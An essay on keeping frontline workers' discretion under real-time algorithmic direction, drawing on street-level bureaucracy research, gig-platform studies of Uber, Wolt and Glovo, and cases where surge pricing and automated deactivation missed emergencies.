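# Preserving frontline discretion when AI directs workers in real time

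## What frontline discretion is and why it matters

Frontline discretion is the freedom of workers who deal directly with people to choose among courses of action, in practice as well as on paper. Police officers, welfare officials and ambulance crews have it. So do drivers, couriers and the dispatchers who assign and redirect drivers, couriers or emergency crews, though software now makes many of the choices these workers used to make. Researchers use the term "algorithmic management" for the use of software to assign work or to direct, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers.

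Suppose a courier is cycling down a side street with a restaurant order. The app shows a route and a countdown with six minutes left. A man is sitting on the kerb with blood on his face, and nobody else is around. The courier can stop, call an ambulance and wait with him, or ride on and deliver on time. The app has no record of the man. If the courier stops, the countdown continues and the app displays an instruction to proceed.

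The route, the countdown and the message are real-time direction, meaning instructions that software issues and revises while the work is under way. The man's injury is a morally salient fact, a feature of a situation that gives a reason to act differently. An unsafe road would be another. The platform's terms may allow couriers to stop whenever they like, but if this courier loses the fee or the next hour's jobs by stopping, the courier has less discretion than the terms suggest.

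Any act that differs from the system's instruction is a departure, whether or not anyone permits it. An override is a permitted departure in which the worker replaces the instruction with another choice, such as a different route. A refusal means declining or stopping the task, with or without substituting another, and escalation means passing the decision to a person with more authority. All of these are easier when there is slack, meaning time, pay or capacity left unallocated so that a worker can deal with the unexpected. Human oversight is the supervision of an automated system by people whose job is to watch and correct it. Deactivation is the platform's suspension or closure of the courier's account, and human review is a person's reconsideration of an automated decision of that kind.

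### Choices that add up to policy

The theory of frontline discretion began as a theory about public officials. Michael Lipsky, an American political scientist, outlined it in a conference paper, *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1969), and developed it in the book *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). He used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public workers, such as teachers, police officers, judges and welfare caseworkers, who deal with people directly and whose case-by-case choices become the policy people experience.

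Frontline workers have discretion despite the many rules that surround them, partly because those rules leave so much unsettled. An agency may owe its clients speed, fairness and personal attention all at once, and its directives rarely rank them. Time is also short. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) points out that a tax office would need far more staff than it has to check every return in full, so officials have to choose which ones to check fully. People also turn up with circumstances that no legislator foresaw, and someone has to decide whether an applicant is fit for work or whether a student's parents are really refusing to pay.

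Each choice is small, but the choices add up. *Street–Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019) gives the example of officers who never ticket drivers only just over the speed limit, so that the limit people live under is higher than the one on the sign. Lipsky concluded that the decisions and routines of these workers "effectively become the public policies they carry out". This was partly a warning, because overburdened workers cope by simplifying, and Lipsky argued that their simplifications about clients can divert a policy from its aims and deny people the even-handed treatment they expect. Lipsky also held that nobody could program street-level work, because it calls for judgement about the person in front of the worker, although by then Dutch agencies had been programming parts of it for more than a decade.

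### From street level to system level

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) followed two of those agencies. Officials in the state student grants department originally judged each applicant's ability and need individually. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept no proper accounts and sometimes rang students to ask how they were getting on. Bovens and Zouridis call this stage the street-level bureaucracy, in which the official handling the case holds the discretion and computers at most store records.

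The department mechanised in the mid-1960s. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, because a printed decision needed fixed categories and those categories needed fixed questions. By the early 1980s the responsible official could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposed decision. After a new Student Finance Act in 1986, most staff just typed in forms. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy, in which a person still handles the case but templates and decision trees have replaced most of the judgement. Staff keep some discretion in how they read the forms and enter the data, and a few officials keep more because they hear objections.

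In a system-level bureaucracy, officials no longer even enter the data. Applicants do that themselves, agencies exchange records, and software makes the decision. According to Zouridis and colleagues, in 2014 computers decided 77 per cent of Dutch child benefit applications and settled around 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. The people who build the system now hold the discretion. They choose how to define a vague word in a statute and which databases to link, and each choice affects thousands of cases they never see. Designers can also get the law wrong on that scale. For example, an administrative court rejected the way they had translated the rules on students' travel expenses into the grants software.

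Bovens and Zouridis limited their argument to large agencies that process routine cases under a legal framework, and left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. Driving and delivery fit the sequence awkwardly. As long as a person has to carry the meal, the courier cannot drop out of the process as the grants official did. But the courier works through a screen, and designers elsewhere have already decided how the software orders the jobs, picks the route and sets the time allowed. Zouridis and colleagues describe something similar in policing, where officers still work on the street but algorithms determine where they go.

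Bovens and Zouridis suggest that this in-between position, the screen-level bureaucracy, may rank last of the three from the standpoint of the constitutional state. In a note to their article, they mention research on expert systems which found that most errors occurred where the software gave incomplete support, because civil servants then relied on it too heavily. A courier whose app handles nearly every trip well has the same reason to stop checking it.

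### Curtailment and enablement

Researchers disagree about how much frontline discretion technology removes. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government*, Buffat (2015) named the two positions the curtailment thesis and the enablement thesis. The first is that technology reduces or abolishes frontline discretion. The second is that it gives workers and citizens more resources for action, such as time or knowledge. One app can do both. A live map lets a new driver find a way round a closed road, which only an experienced driver could have done before, while the countdown on the same screen discourages the driver from stopping to help someone.

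Busch and Henriksen (2018) reviewed 44 articles on "digital discretion", their term for computer routines that influence or replace a worker's judgement. They lean towards the view that these routines curtail workers' discretion, and conclude that the scope of street-level bureaucracy is shrinking. In their reading, digital discretion can strengthen ethical and democratic values while weakening professional and relational ones. The outcome also depends on the setting, including how professionalised the workers are.

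Some frontline workers continue to rely on their own judgment when technology informs or advises them. According to Ranerup and colleagues, Busch found that technology did not unduly influence discretion in a Norwegian court, partly because of the social complexity of the cases and the caseworkers' advocacy skills. Paraciani and Rizza (2025) report that digital tools gave frontline workers more information about people's situations, but that the workers used the tools only in part and favoured their traditional relationship with clients. In *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), police officers followed AI recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, and explanations of the recommendations made no difference to their trust. Such discretion can help workers catch a faulty recommendation, but it can also let an officer's prejudice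 prevail over a sound one.

*Automation and discretion* (de Boer and Raaphorst, 2021) tested the curtailment thesis by surveying 549 inspectors at the Dutch food and consumer product safety authority, 82 of whom worked with a system named INSPECT. The authority, whose inspectors visit slaughterhouses, restaurants and farms, began rolling out the system in 2018. Inspectors entered their observations, the system generated a verdict on compliance, and inspectors needed a supervisor's permission to deviate from it. The survey measured perceived discretion with one item, which asked how far working with the agency's intervention policy felt like wearing a harness.

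Inspectors who used INSPECT perceived somewhat less discretion. The association was small (a standardised coefficient of −0.086) and met only a lenient test of significance (p = 0.069). These inspectors also described a more legalistic style of enforcement, in which they applied rules more strictly. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, they were also more inclined to consider other people's opinions, such as those of fellow inspectors, though this result too met only the lenient test. The researchers detected no difference in how far inspectors explained rules and weighed mitigating circumstances.

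Perceived discretion did not account for the link between INSPECT and any of the enforcement styles, so the data did not support the idea that the system makes inspectors stricter by making them feel less free. Inspectors who felt freer did, however, report paying more attention to circumstances. De Boer and Raaphorst suggest that the system may steer behaviour directly, because inspectors have to fit what they observe into its format.

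The survey was taken at one point in time, so it cannot show that INSPECT caused any of these differences, and a single question is a weak measure of how free people feel. Still, the result should worry anyone who plans to check a dispatch system by asking drivers whether they feel free, because a countdown could change how they drive without changing their answer. After reviewing 168 articles, Johansson (2025) argues more broadly in *Research on digital discretion* that the field concentrates on how individual workers cope with new technology and neglects the political content of the policies behind it. Applied to a delivery platform, this criticism means also asking who decided that six minutes was enough.

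### Revising a rule before or after the decision

Alkhatib and Bernstein offer a different reason for keeping people at the front line. They argue that rules never cover every case, so whoever applies them must sometimes work out what they mean for a new kind of case. A person can do this before deciding, whereas an algorithm applies its existing decision boundary and at best adjusts it afterwards, when somebody complains or supplies new training data.

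Facebook's enforcement of its ban on nudity is a clear example of frontline discretion. After mothers protested in 2008, the company made an exception for breastfeeding, and its moderators had to decide whether that covered photographs where the baby was not feeding, or where an older child or an adult was. They debated the purpose of the exception and decided how to interpret it as each new kind of photograph arrived. An image classifier given one of these photographs for the first time would sort it without this debate, possibly with high confidence. More training data helps less than one might expect, because culture keeps changing and rare combinations of circumstances stay rare even in a much larger dataset.

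This was a fair description of the systems in use in 2019, but it no longer holds for algorithms in general. Current language models can take a written policy and an account of an unfamiliar case, explain the policy's purpose, compare several readings and choose one before they answer. Alkhatib and Bernstein wrote that an algorithm could believably take over a street-level role if it showed some capacity to reflect on the novelty of a case and the implications of a decision before making it. Models that reason before answering can now do much of this.

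Alkhatib and Bernstein's argument is still correct in part, because they also assumed that algorithms would keep making confident mistakes in unusual cases, and reasoning before deciding does not rule these out. A model also may not apply its new interpretation to the next case. Unlike a police officer, who remembers yesterday's decision, a model with fixed parameters cannot use an earlier ruling unless its operator stores it and supplies it again.

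For the courier, though, the larger obstacles are outside the model. A dispatch program that calculates routes and deadlines from locations and times may have no step where a model considers the case. If there is such a step, the model can reason about the man on the kerb only if it receives information about him, which is one of many kinds of fact a system can miss. The operator must also have authorised the model to extend the deadline. A platform could have a model read a courier's report of an injury and extend the deadline within seconds, but this would still depend on the courier noticing the man and feeling free to stop.

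### The moral case for discretion, and the case against it

Defenders of discretion start from the different things that people can reasonably ask of a public service. Writing about his book *When the State Meets the Street* on the website Rorotoko, the political theorist Bernardo Zacka lists efficiency, fairness, responsiveness to individual needs, and respect. He spent eight months doing fieldwork in an anti-poverty agency in the northeastern United States and found that these demands conflict throughout the day. When a client begins to talk about a painful personal problem while the waiting room fills up, for example, the worker must decide whether to listen or cut the story short. No rule settles this choice in advance, so the worker has to act as a moral agent, someone who weighs reasons and takes responsibility for the result.

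But Zacka's account is also a reason not to simply leave workers to their own judgment. Workers who cannot meet all the demands of the job tend to narrow their idea of what it requires, often without noticing. One focuses on efficiency, another on care for the needy, and each neglects the other values. Scarcity drives this narrowing, and a countdown adds to the scarcity while measuring only one of the four values. Couriers who work under a countdown for long enough may stop seeing a person on the kerb as their concern.

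Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice, the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits, without comparison to earlier cases or generalisation from them. A statistical model that uses only delivery times cannot distinguish between two couriers who each arrive nine minutes late, even if one of them spent those minutes with an injured man.

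The word "only" is disputable. A model that reads a courier's written explanation can take account of facts no one listed in advance, and human judges also generalise from the cases they remember. Defenders of Binns can reply that the model's response still derives from patterns in past text, and that a person's judgement is more than that. Either way, the two late couriers need a way to get the missing fact to a decision-maker who can act on it.

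One argument against discretion is that it allows unequal treatment. The Dutch grants officials who rang students to see how they were doing also gave women smaller grants than men, reasoning that women could sew their own clothes. Bovens and Zouridis recount that the head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. Officials in other countries did far worse, and researchers have also measured discrimination by drivers. De Boer and Raaphorst cite several studies in which automated systems reduced unequal outcomes, including one on unemployment insurance in which women's outcomes improved.

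Discretion is also unpredictable. Before 1990, a Dutch motorist stopped for speeding might get a warning or a ticket depending on the impression he made on the officer. And it is hard to hold officials accountable for thousands of small decisions that nobody else witnesses. Over the twentieth century, states responded by constraining officials with detailed statutes, superiors who had to countersign decisions, and courts that heard appeals.

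Removing the official leaves decisions just as arbitrary if the rule ignores relevant facts. A Dutch prosecutor could once reduce a speeding fine when the driver proved that a road sign had been missing. The automated system that replaced this procedure imposed a fixed fine for driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit, whatever the circumstances. Bovens and Zouridis call this arbitrariness too, caused by excessive rigidity rather than partiality.

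Binns acknowledges that individual justice is in tension with consistency, and that human judgement can create injustice when only some people receive it. If couriers stop for the injured only in neighbourhoods where they feel at ease, injured people elsewhere go without their help. A platform could respond with a rule that every courier may stop for an injured person without penalty. This would make treatment more even, and it is hard to see a good objection to it. But couriers would still have to judge whether a man on the kerb is hurt or merely resting, and the rule would not cover emergencies that its drafters did not foresee.

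### How far the theory fits drivers and couriers

Some workers under real-time direction, such as ambulance dispatchers in a public service, are street-level bureaucrats in Lipsky's own sense. Most couriers and ride-hail drivers work for private companies, but they too apply general instructions to the people in front of them, and their choices also add up. If couriers on a platform never stop for injured people, the platform in effect has a policy of not stopping, even if its written rules differ.

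Alkhatib and Bernstein had already applied the theory to private platforms, but with the worker as the person being judged. They compare the software that accepts or rejects work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to a factory foreman. A foreman could consider the constraints under which a worker had produced an odd piece of work, but the software checks whether the work resembles other work, so a worker with an unusual but correct answer may go unpaid. A courier both judges what to do in the street and is then judged by software for having done it.

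Public officials get their discretion from statute, and legislators, superiors and courts can all demand reasons for how they use it. Private workers such as couriers have no public mandate, since their instructions come from a company and no legislature has asked them to interpret the law. Their claim to discretion has to rest on their presence at the scene, because anyone who finds an injured man has a reason to help him. This supports wide latitude in emergencies and on dangerous roads, but not comparable authority to decide which customers deserve a delivery.

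Couriers usually lack professional standing too. A nurse who departs from a protocol can appeal to training, a code of practice and colleagues who would have done the same. If professionalisation affects what technology does to discretion, as Busch and Henriksen conclude, then findings about courts and welfare offices probably overstate how well couriers can resist an app. Couriers also rarely have anything like a civil servant's tenure. An official with a secure post who ignores a guideline can expect to keep the job while a superior looks into the reasons. A platform can deactivate a courier before investigating, so stopping for ten minutes to help an injured man may put the courier's whole income at risk.

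## Trace how the system limits what drivers and couriers can do

Deactivation is the most drastic limit on a courier's discretion, but many others take effect before the courier reaches the man on the kerb. One way to find them is to follow a single job from offer to completion and ask at each step what else the courier could have done. *21st-Century Sandwichmen* (Widera, 2025) is built around one delivery by a bicycle courier in Los Angeles. Researchers with access to platform data can work on a larger scale. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (Chen, Lan and colleagues, 2022) combined behavioural data on 100,000 couriers in China with interviews with 15 couriers. Interviews can bring out what couriers would rather have done, in addition to what the data show they did.

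Workers can lose a choice in four ways. The app may not offer the option, the platform may withhold the information they need to choose, the platform may allow the choice but make it expensive, or workers may stop looking for alternatives. Recording which of these applies at each step is useful because they need different remedies. For example, adding a "pause" button does not help a courier who cannot afford to pause.

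### Options missing from the app

Some of the earliest detailed evidence comes from ride-hailing. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015), in *Working with Machines*, interviewed 21 Uber and Lyft drivers in 13 US cities and 12 passengers, and analysed 128 posts from drivers' forums. Drivers had about 15 seconds to accept a request and could decline it only by letting the time run out. They could not choose among several requests or set preferences for particular kinds of ride.

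One interviewee also drove a yellow cab, and its dispatch system showed him all incoming requests. He used it to pick up airport trips on Thursday afternoons, or to move to another part of the city when he tired of the one he was in. He could still drive to the same neighbourhoods for Uber or Lyft, but that did not guarantee him a request from there.

The apps also gave drivers no effective way to explain a refusal. At night, some women turned down male passengers without profile pictures, and drivers often avoided passengers whom others had reported on the forums for bad behaviour. These refusals lowered a driver's acceptance rate as much as refusals made for convenience. Some drivers emailed the company to explain, and often heard nothing back.

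Lee and colleagues did not observe serious problems from this inflexibility. But 19 of their 21 drivers worked part time, and none had driven for more than a year. Interviews with so few people could easily miss the rare emergency in which a driver most needs to refuse.

### Information that comes too late

In *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, Rosenblat and Stark (2016) studied Uber drivers from December 2014 to September 2015. They collected about 1,350 items, largely from five online forums, and interviewed seven drivers. They acknowledge that forum posters may have stronger opinions or more grievances than other drivers, but the app features the paper describes could affect any driver.

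At the time, Uber did not show drivers the destination or the fare until they had accepted a ride. A driver in Raleigh, North Carolina, said he might drive 15 minutes to carry someone half a mile. A driver in the study by Lee and colleagues complained that the map showing the pickup point was too zoomed in for anyone unfamiliar with the area to decide in time whether to accept.

One reasonable argument for hiding the destination is that it stops drivers from refusing to serve particular neighbourhoods. Rosenblat and Stark accept that this may prevent some discrimination. But hiding it also stops a driver from noticing that the trip leads down a road that floods.

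Uber has since changed this in many places. Uber's *All new upfront fares* says that drivers see the fare on every request before accepting it, and Uber has also announced that they will see where they are going. Other Uber pages attach conditions. *Upcoming changes to the driver app* says that drivers who have lost these details will get them back once they have accepted 5 of their last 10 trips, and that cancellations count as declined trips. In some markets, Uber shows a trip's duration and direction only to drivers in the higher tiers of its rewards programme, who must also accept at least 85 per cent of requests. These pages are undated and the terms vary by market, so an auditor should check which version applies locally.

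Under terms like these, a driver who turns down several trips because they look unsafe may lose access to the details needed to recognise the next unsafe one.

Drivers who know the fare also cannot tell what they give up by declining, because that depends on what the next offer will pay. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in the UK between 2016 and 2024, using records the drivers had a legal right to obtain. It found that pay was less predictable after Uber introduced "dynamic" pricing in London in early 2023, which allowed the passenger's price and the driver's pay to vary independently. The app does not show drivers what the passenger paid, and Uber bars them from asking.

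### Choices that cost money or work

In 2015 Uber drivers could decline only a limited number of trips. Rosenblat and Stark report that Uber required high acceptance rates, such as 80 or 90 per cent, and low cancellation rates, such as 5 per cent in San Francisco. Drivers risked deactivation if they cancelled unprofitable trips. Uber also offered some drivers a guaranteed hourly income, typically if they accepted 90 per cent of requests, completed one trip an hour and stayed online for at least 50 minutes of every hour. A driver who went offline for a quarter of an hour to wait with an injured person would have broken the last condition.

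Drivers could also lose pay for taking a different route. Uber cut a driver's pay for a trip near Austin, Texas, roughly in half after a passenger complained that the route was inefficient. Uber restored the money after he sent in dashboard-camera footage showing that the passenger, who was very drunk, had directed him turn by turn. Without the footage, he would have had only his own account to dispute the complaint.

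Some departures from the expected trip now cost drivers less. Uber's *More choice on trip requests* promises a higher fare if unexpected traffic makes a trip much longer, and indicates that drivers who find a shorter or faster route will typically still earn the original fare. Neither provision covers a stop to help a stranger. The customer, who can often follow the courier on a map, may also complain about the delay. *When Data Becomes Judgment*, a 2026 study of food delivery platforms, notes that complaints and ratings affect couriers' income and future orders.

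The same penalty hurts some workers more than others. Van Doorn (2024) spent five years researching food delivery and domestic cleaning in Amsterdam, Berlin and New York. *The contingencies of platform power and risk management in the gig economy* argues that a platform's power over workers depends partly on the rest of their lives, including family support, debts and other income. A student who delivers two evenings a week can give up a fee that a parent needs for the rent. Anyone tracing a job should therefore ask how much departing from the system's instructions would hurt the worker who depends on the platform most.

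### When workers stop looking for alternatives

Lee and colleagues were surprised that most drivers wanted little direct control over which trips they got. They suggest that freedom over working hours may have made up for the lack of control, or that the drivers had never used a system that gave them more. The second explanation fits the cab driver, who had used such a system and missed it. This is only one person's experience, but it is a reason not to treat a lack of complaints as evidence that workers need no other options.

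Drivers can also lose the habit of checking the app's directions. In *Algorithmic management in a work context*, Jarrahi, Newlands and colleagues call one attitude that workers may develop towards algorithms "cognitive complacency". For a driver, this would mean following the app's route without considering another street. Experience offers some protection. One driver in the study by Lee and colleagues mostly ignored the app's map of high-priced areas because he had lived in the city for 35 years. A newcomer who has learned the city through the app has less independent knowledge to check it against.

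New devices could make it easier or harder to notice alternatives. Jarrahi and colleagues describe wristbands and harnesses that analyse workers' performance and vibrate to nudge them. In October 2025 Amazon announced that it was developing glasses that show delivery drivers walking directions and other instructions in their field of view. Drivers who do not have to look down at a phone may see more of the street, or they may focus on the display and see less. An in-cab assistant that speaks its directions could have either effect, but if it also accepts spoken messages, a driver could report a blocked road or an injured person without stopping to type. Product announcements don't show what drivers notice while using these devices, so a company should find out before making them compulsory.

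### Many choices, most of them small

Workers can lose important choices and still feel they have plenty. Cameron (2024), a management scholar at the Wharton School, studied ride-hailing for seven years and found that many drivers liked the work and felt they had choices in it. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Cameron said a driver might complete a dozen rides in a shift but interact with the algorithm more than a hundred times. Many of these interactions involve a decision, such as whether to take a ride, move to a busier area or switch the app off.

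Drivers responded to the app in two ways. Some used what Cameron calls engagement tactics, generally following the app's nudges. Others used deviance tactics, manipulating the information they gave the system, for example by declining several rides in a row in the hope of pushing up prices. Both groups came to see themselves as skilful, and both kept working in ways that served the company. Cameron calls this consent, meaning active and enthusiastic participation, and argues that it can hide what is wrong with the job.

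The idea of work games goes back to the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked in a factory where the workers made a game of beating their quotas. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) explains that the game relieved the tedium and also raised output for the employer. The paper's two-year study of Amazon warehouses, which included 16 interviews, describes similar "tricks" among workers whose every scan the company tracks.

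*Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy*, a 2026 essay on labour and ideology, argues that AI at work mainly intensifies surveillance and makes decisions opaque, and disputes that it generally produces this kind of consent. Cameron's long fieldwork is more direct evidence about ride-hailing. But the two accounts are partly compatible, because drivers can enjoy the game while under close surveillance.

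Discretion depends more on what workers can decide than on how many decisions they make. The choices Cameron describes are mostly about when and where to work and which rides to take. A driver could make a hundred of these choices in a shift and never be able to extend a deadline for a good reason.

Workarounds are an unreliable substitute for discretion. One Lyft driver in the study by Lee and colleagues knew that the app searched a wider area the longer a driver waited, so he switched it off and on at traffic lights to avoid distant requests. Drivers who did not know this had to accept those requests or let their acceptance rate fall. Platforms also respond to such tactics, so one that works this month may not work next month. Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026) interviewed 37 managers in food and grocery delivery for *Algorithmic management and worker agency*. They describe a cycle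 in which platforms notice workers' tactics, interpret them and act on them.

### Why Wolt was more lenient

App-based management can be gentler than it was at Uber. *Working with Wolt* (Kusk and Bossen, 2022) describes "lenient algorithmic management" at Wolt, a food delivery platform. The study drew on one researcher's six months as a Wolt courier and on interviews and informal conversations with other couriers. Wolt did not impose penalties or cut couriers' pay, and couriers were positive about this. A human support team worked alongside the software, and couriers could ask its staff to deal with customers or cancel delayed orders.

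Wolt did not penalize departures that Uber would have punished in 2015, and, unlike Uber, it gave couriers someone to contact who could change what happened to an order. Wolt may also have assigned work differently. In a report by AlgorithmWatch, the company says its dispatch algorithm considers only the location and vehicle type of online couriers and does not rank them. AlgorithmWatch could not verify this, and a rider in Berlin was still unsure how the algorithm worked after ten months.

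Couriers faced economic pressure even under lenient management. To earn well, they had to work at peak hours and carry several orders at once, which left little slack for an emergency.

Wolt's leniency also varied. In Notes from Below's *A cycle of struggles in Copenhagen* (2020), a Wolt courier who had moved from Sheffield recalls expecting Denmark's strong labour movement to prevent the exploitation familiar from Britain, and being disappointed. Szabó (2025), who did fieldwork in Budapest from January to April 2025, found that Wolt had outsourced the management of migrant couriers to fleet companies, which controlled them more tightly and acted as an additional boss alongside the platform.

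Comparing Uber with Wolt cannot isolate the effect of any one feature, because the two differ in too many other respects, including the service and the local labour market. Studies within food delivery come closer. For *Algorithmic Control in Platform Food Delivery Work*, Griesbach, Reich and colleagues (2019) interviewed 55 workers and surveyed 955. They found that all the platforms used algorithmic management but constrained workers' schedules and activities to different degrees. In *Chained to the App*, Schreyer found that multinational delivery platforms in Germany centralised control, while courier cooperatives gave more weight to trust and self-determination. Jarrahi and colleagues point out that organisations decide both where to use an algorithm and whether to carry out its recommendations automatically. A platform that wants couriers to be able to stop for an injured person can therefore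 keep its dispatch software and change the penalties couriers face.

### Whether algorithmic management makes people less helpful

A courier needs the will to help as well as the freedom to do so. In *Deployment of Algorithms in Management Tasks Reduces Prosocial Motivation*, Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues ran five studies with 3,153 participants to test whether management by algorithm weakens people's motivation to help others. They registered their plans before collecting the data.

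*The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (TUM School of Management, 2024) describes the main studies, which began with a survey of workers in transport, distribution and logistics. Workers under algorithmic management were less inclined to help colleagues, even after the researchers accounted for differences in income, job satisfaction and other factors.

A survey cannot rule out every other explanation, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They paid about 1,000 online gig workers to write advertising slogans for a German van-rental company, and randomly assigned either an algorithm or a person to guide and evaluate each worker. They then invited the workers to advise others on writing slogans. Workers under the algorithm offered roughly 20 per cent less advice, and their advice was worse. The quality of the slogans did not differ significantly between the two groups, so a company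 that measured only the slogans would have missed the effect.

In a further study, participants read about a manager who either evaluated workers or planned their schedules, with or without the help of an algorithm. The algorithm reduced prosocial motivation only when the manager was evaluating workers. This limits what the research implies for dispatch, which is largely scheduling. But a platform can use a countdown both to tell the courier when to arrive and to judge whether the courier was late.

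Giving advice on slogans is also very different from stopping for a stranger who is bleeding, because the advice takes only a little typing and stopping may cost the courier a fee. But a visible injury is a much stronger reason to help. The slogan experiment involved real paid work but only a single task. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, published in 2025, notes that one-off tasks miss the effects of repeated evaluation and feedback, which couriers may experience many times a day.

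The effect may also depend on how much people already care. Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, recruited 1,491 US volunteers to write fundraising messages for a charity that works on food insecurity. Evaluation by AI reduced effort by 11 to 14 per cent among those with little commitment to the cause, and had no effect on those with a strong commitment. If couriers respond similarly, those who feel strongly about helping will stop to help whether a person or an AI manages them, while those who feel less strongly will stop less often under AI. That is plausible where a platform uses live direction to evaluate people, but a platform cannot use these experiments to estimate how many of its drivers would ride past someone who needs help.

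Regular contact among workers may partly remedy this, since it weakened the link between algorithmic management and unhelpfulness in the logistics survey. Couriers who work alone and rarely meet one another have less of this protection.

### A map of one delivery

The map below follows the courier from the first section through one order. The platform is imaginary, but most of its limits resemble those in the studies above. The man on the kerb appears in only one row, but the earlier rows affect how hard it is for the courier to stop for him. For instance, if the restaurant hands over the food eight minutes late and the deadline stays the same, the courier loses most of the slack before setting off.

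| Point in the job | Who decides | How the limit works |
|---|---|---|
| Going online | The courier | **Costly choice.** The courier may work at any hour, but most of the money comes at mealtimes. |
| Receiving an offer | The dispatch software, under the platform's rules | **Missing option.** The app shows one order and no others. |
| Accepting or declining | The courier, within 15 seconds | **Withheld information and costly choice.** The offer shows the fee but not the full route, so the courier cannot spot a dangerous road. Declining lowers the acceptance rate. |
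| Waiting for the food | The restaurant controls the wait, and the platform controls the deadline | **Missing option.** The courier cannot report the delay in the app, and the countdown continues. |
| Choosing a route | The courier, guided by the map | **No search for alternatives.** The app permits other streets, but after months of following the line the courier no longer considers them. |
| Seeing the injured man | The courier | **Missing option and costly choice.** The app has no emergency pause. Stopping puts the fee and later offers at risk. |
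| Asking for more time | A support worker, if one answers | **Missing option.** The support worker can cancel the order but cannot extend the deadline. |
| Handing over the food | The courier and the customer | **Withheld information.** The customer saw the courier stand still on the map, but the app did not show why. |
| Recording the result | The platform's software | **Costly choice.** The software records a late delivery without the reason, and the courier gets fewer offers the next day. |

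## Identify the facts the system cannot see

The courier knows about the injured man, but the dispatch software has no information about him. An emergency pause button would help with that one gap, but a designer also needs to find out what other facts are missing from the software and why. The reason matters because a better sensor can supply a missing fact but won't help if the company already has the fact and doesn't act on it.

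### Five kinds of unseen fact

The classification below groups facts by what keeps them from affecting the instruction. The "objective" is the quantity the software is set to maximise or minimise, such as total delivery time.

| Kind of fact | Why it has no effect | Transport example |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded | No sensor, form or data feed picks it up. | Black ice covers a cycle path. |
| Uncategorised | The system stores some trace of it but has no category for it. | The app logs a ten-minute stop as a delay, because it has no code for helping someone. |
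| Unweighted | The system represents it correctly, but the objective ignores it. | The software receives storm warnings but ranks routes by time alone. |
| Conversational | Somebody has to say it. | A passenger tells the driver that the man outside her flat is a violent former partner. |
| Novel | Neither the designers nor the past data anticipated the situation. | A bridge closes after an attack, and thousands of people try to cross the river by car. |

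These kinds of facts overlap, and solving one problem can expose another. No sensor records the man on the kerb. If the courier reports him, the app may have no category for the report, and if the platform adds one, the dispatch software may still not use it. Alkhatib and Bernstein had novel facts in mind when they argued for keeping people at the front line.

### The message sent after Sebastian Galassi's death

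Sebastian Galassi, a 26-year-old design student, died in Florence on 1 October 2022 after a collision while delivering for Glovo. The next day his family found an email saying Glovo had deactivated his account "for non-compliance with the terms and conditions". Business Insider's *A Glovo driver died in an accident while on duty* (2022) describes the email as an automated response to missed delivery times and quotes the mayor of Florence blaming an algorithm.

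The Italian data protection authority investigated, and its decision, *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (Garante Privacy, 2024), gives a different explanation. Glovo's Italian subsidiary, Foodinho, said that an employee had closed the account manually after hearing about the accident, so that nobody else could use it. The platform required a reason from a fixed list that did not include death, so the employee chose "other". The software then sent a standard message that, the company said, accompanied every change in a rider's status. This is largely the company's own account, but the inspection did find the "other" entry on the platform.

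The employee therefore knew about the death but had no category to record it under. The platform had a category for workplace accidents, with data on the circumstances and the prognosis, so its designers had planned for injuries but apparently not for deaths. A new category only helps if it changes what the software does next. Adding "death" to the list would not have been enough, because the company had no other message to send.

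Less shocking mistakes can go unnoticed under the same code. In 2022 Foodinho deactivated 6,369 Italian accounts and blocked 53,861. An auditor of such a platform should count how many of these decisions staff filed under "other" and read a sample of those.

The decision also describes an "excellence score" that the company calculated for each rider in early 2023, which gave some relevant facts no weight. In Florence, the number of orders delivered made up 45 per cent of the score, customer ratings 33 per cent, work at busy times 17 per cent and missed shifts 5 per cent. A rider who spent Saturday evening with a crash victim would have delivered fewer orders, and nothing in the score would have offset that.

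### Surge pricing in emergencies

Surge pricing raises fares when passengers request more rides than available drivers can provide. In an emergency, the software registers the extra requests but not the reason for them.

During the London Bridge attack of June 2017, Uber suspended surge pricing at around 10:50 pm, nearly an hour after the attack began, Fortune (2017) reported. Uber said it acted once it heard the news, and it refunded fares in the affected areas. People near the bridge already knew why everyone wanted to leave, but the pricing system had no record of the attack, and the price changed when staff supplied that information. After fares jumped during a Sydney rail outage, Uber similarly said it had received no warning that the whole network would stop, according to Triple M's *Uber To Issue Refunds Following Price Surge During Sydney Train Outage*.

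When a gunman attacked passengers on the Brooklyn subway in April 2022, Uber already had a round-the-clock security centre and a policy of capping fares immediately in major emergencies. Fares still spiked, and a passenger tweeted to ask Uber to let frightened people get out safely (Davalos, 2022, *Uber and Lyft halt surge pricing after New York City shooting*). Better monitoring can shorten the delay, but people at the scene will often still know about an emergency first.

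In the Sydney café siege of December 2014, Uber's staff knew what was happening while fares were high. CNNMoney (2014) reported that fares rose to four times the earlier price. In *An Apology*, the company's statement, Curran (2014) explained that surge pricing had started automatically and admitted that leaving it on at first was the wrong decision. The Conversation points out that Uber had promised to cap prices in emergencies after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but did not do so during the siege. Staff may have thought of emergencies as storms, and so seen the siege as a new kind of case. They also had a respectable reason for the high fares, which was to bring more drivers to an area that others were fleeing.

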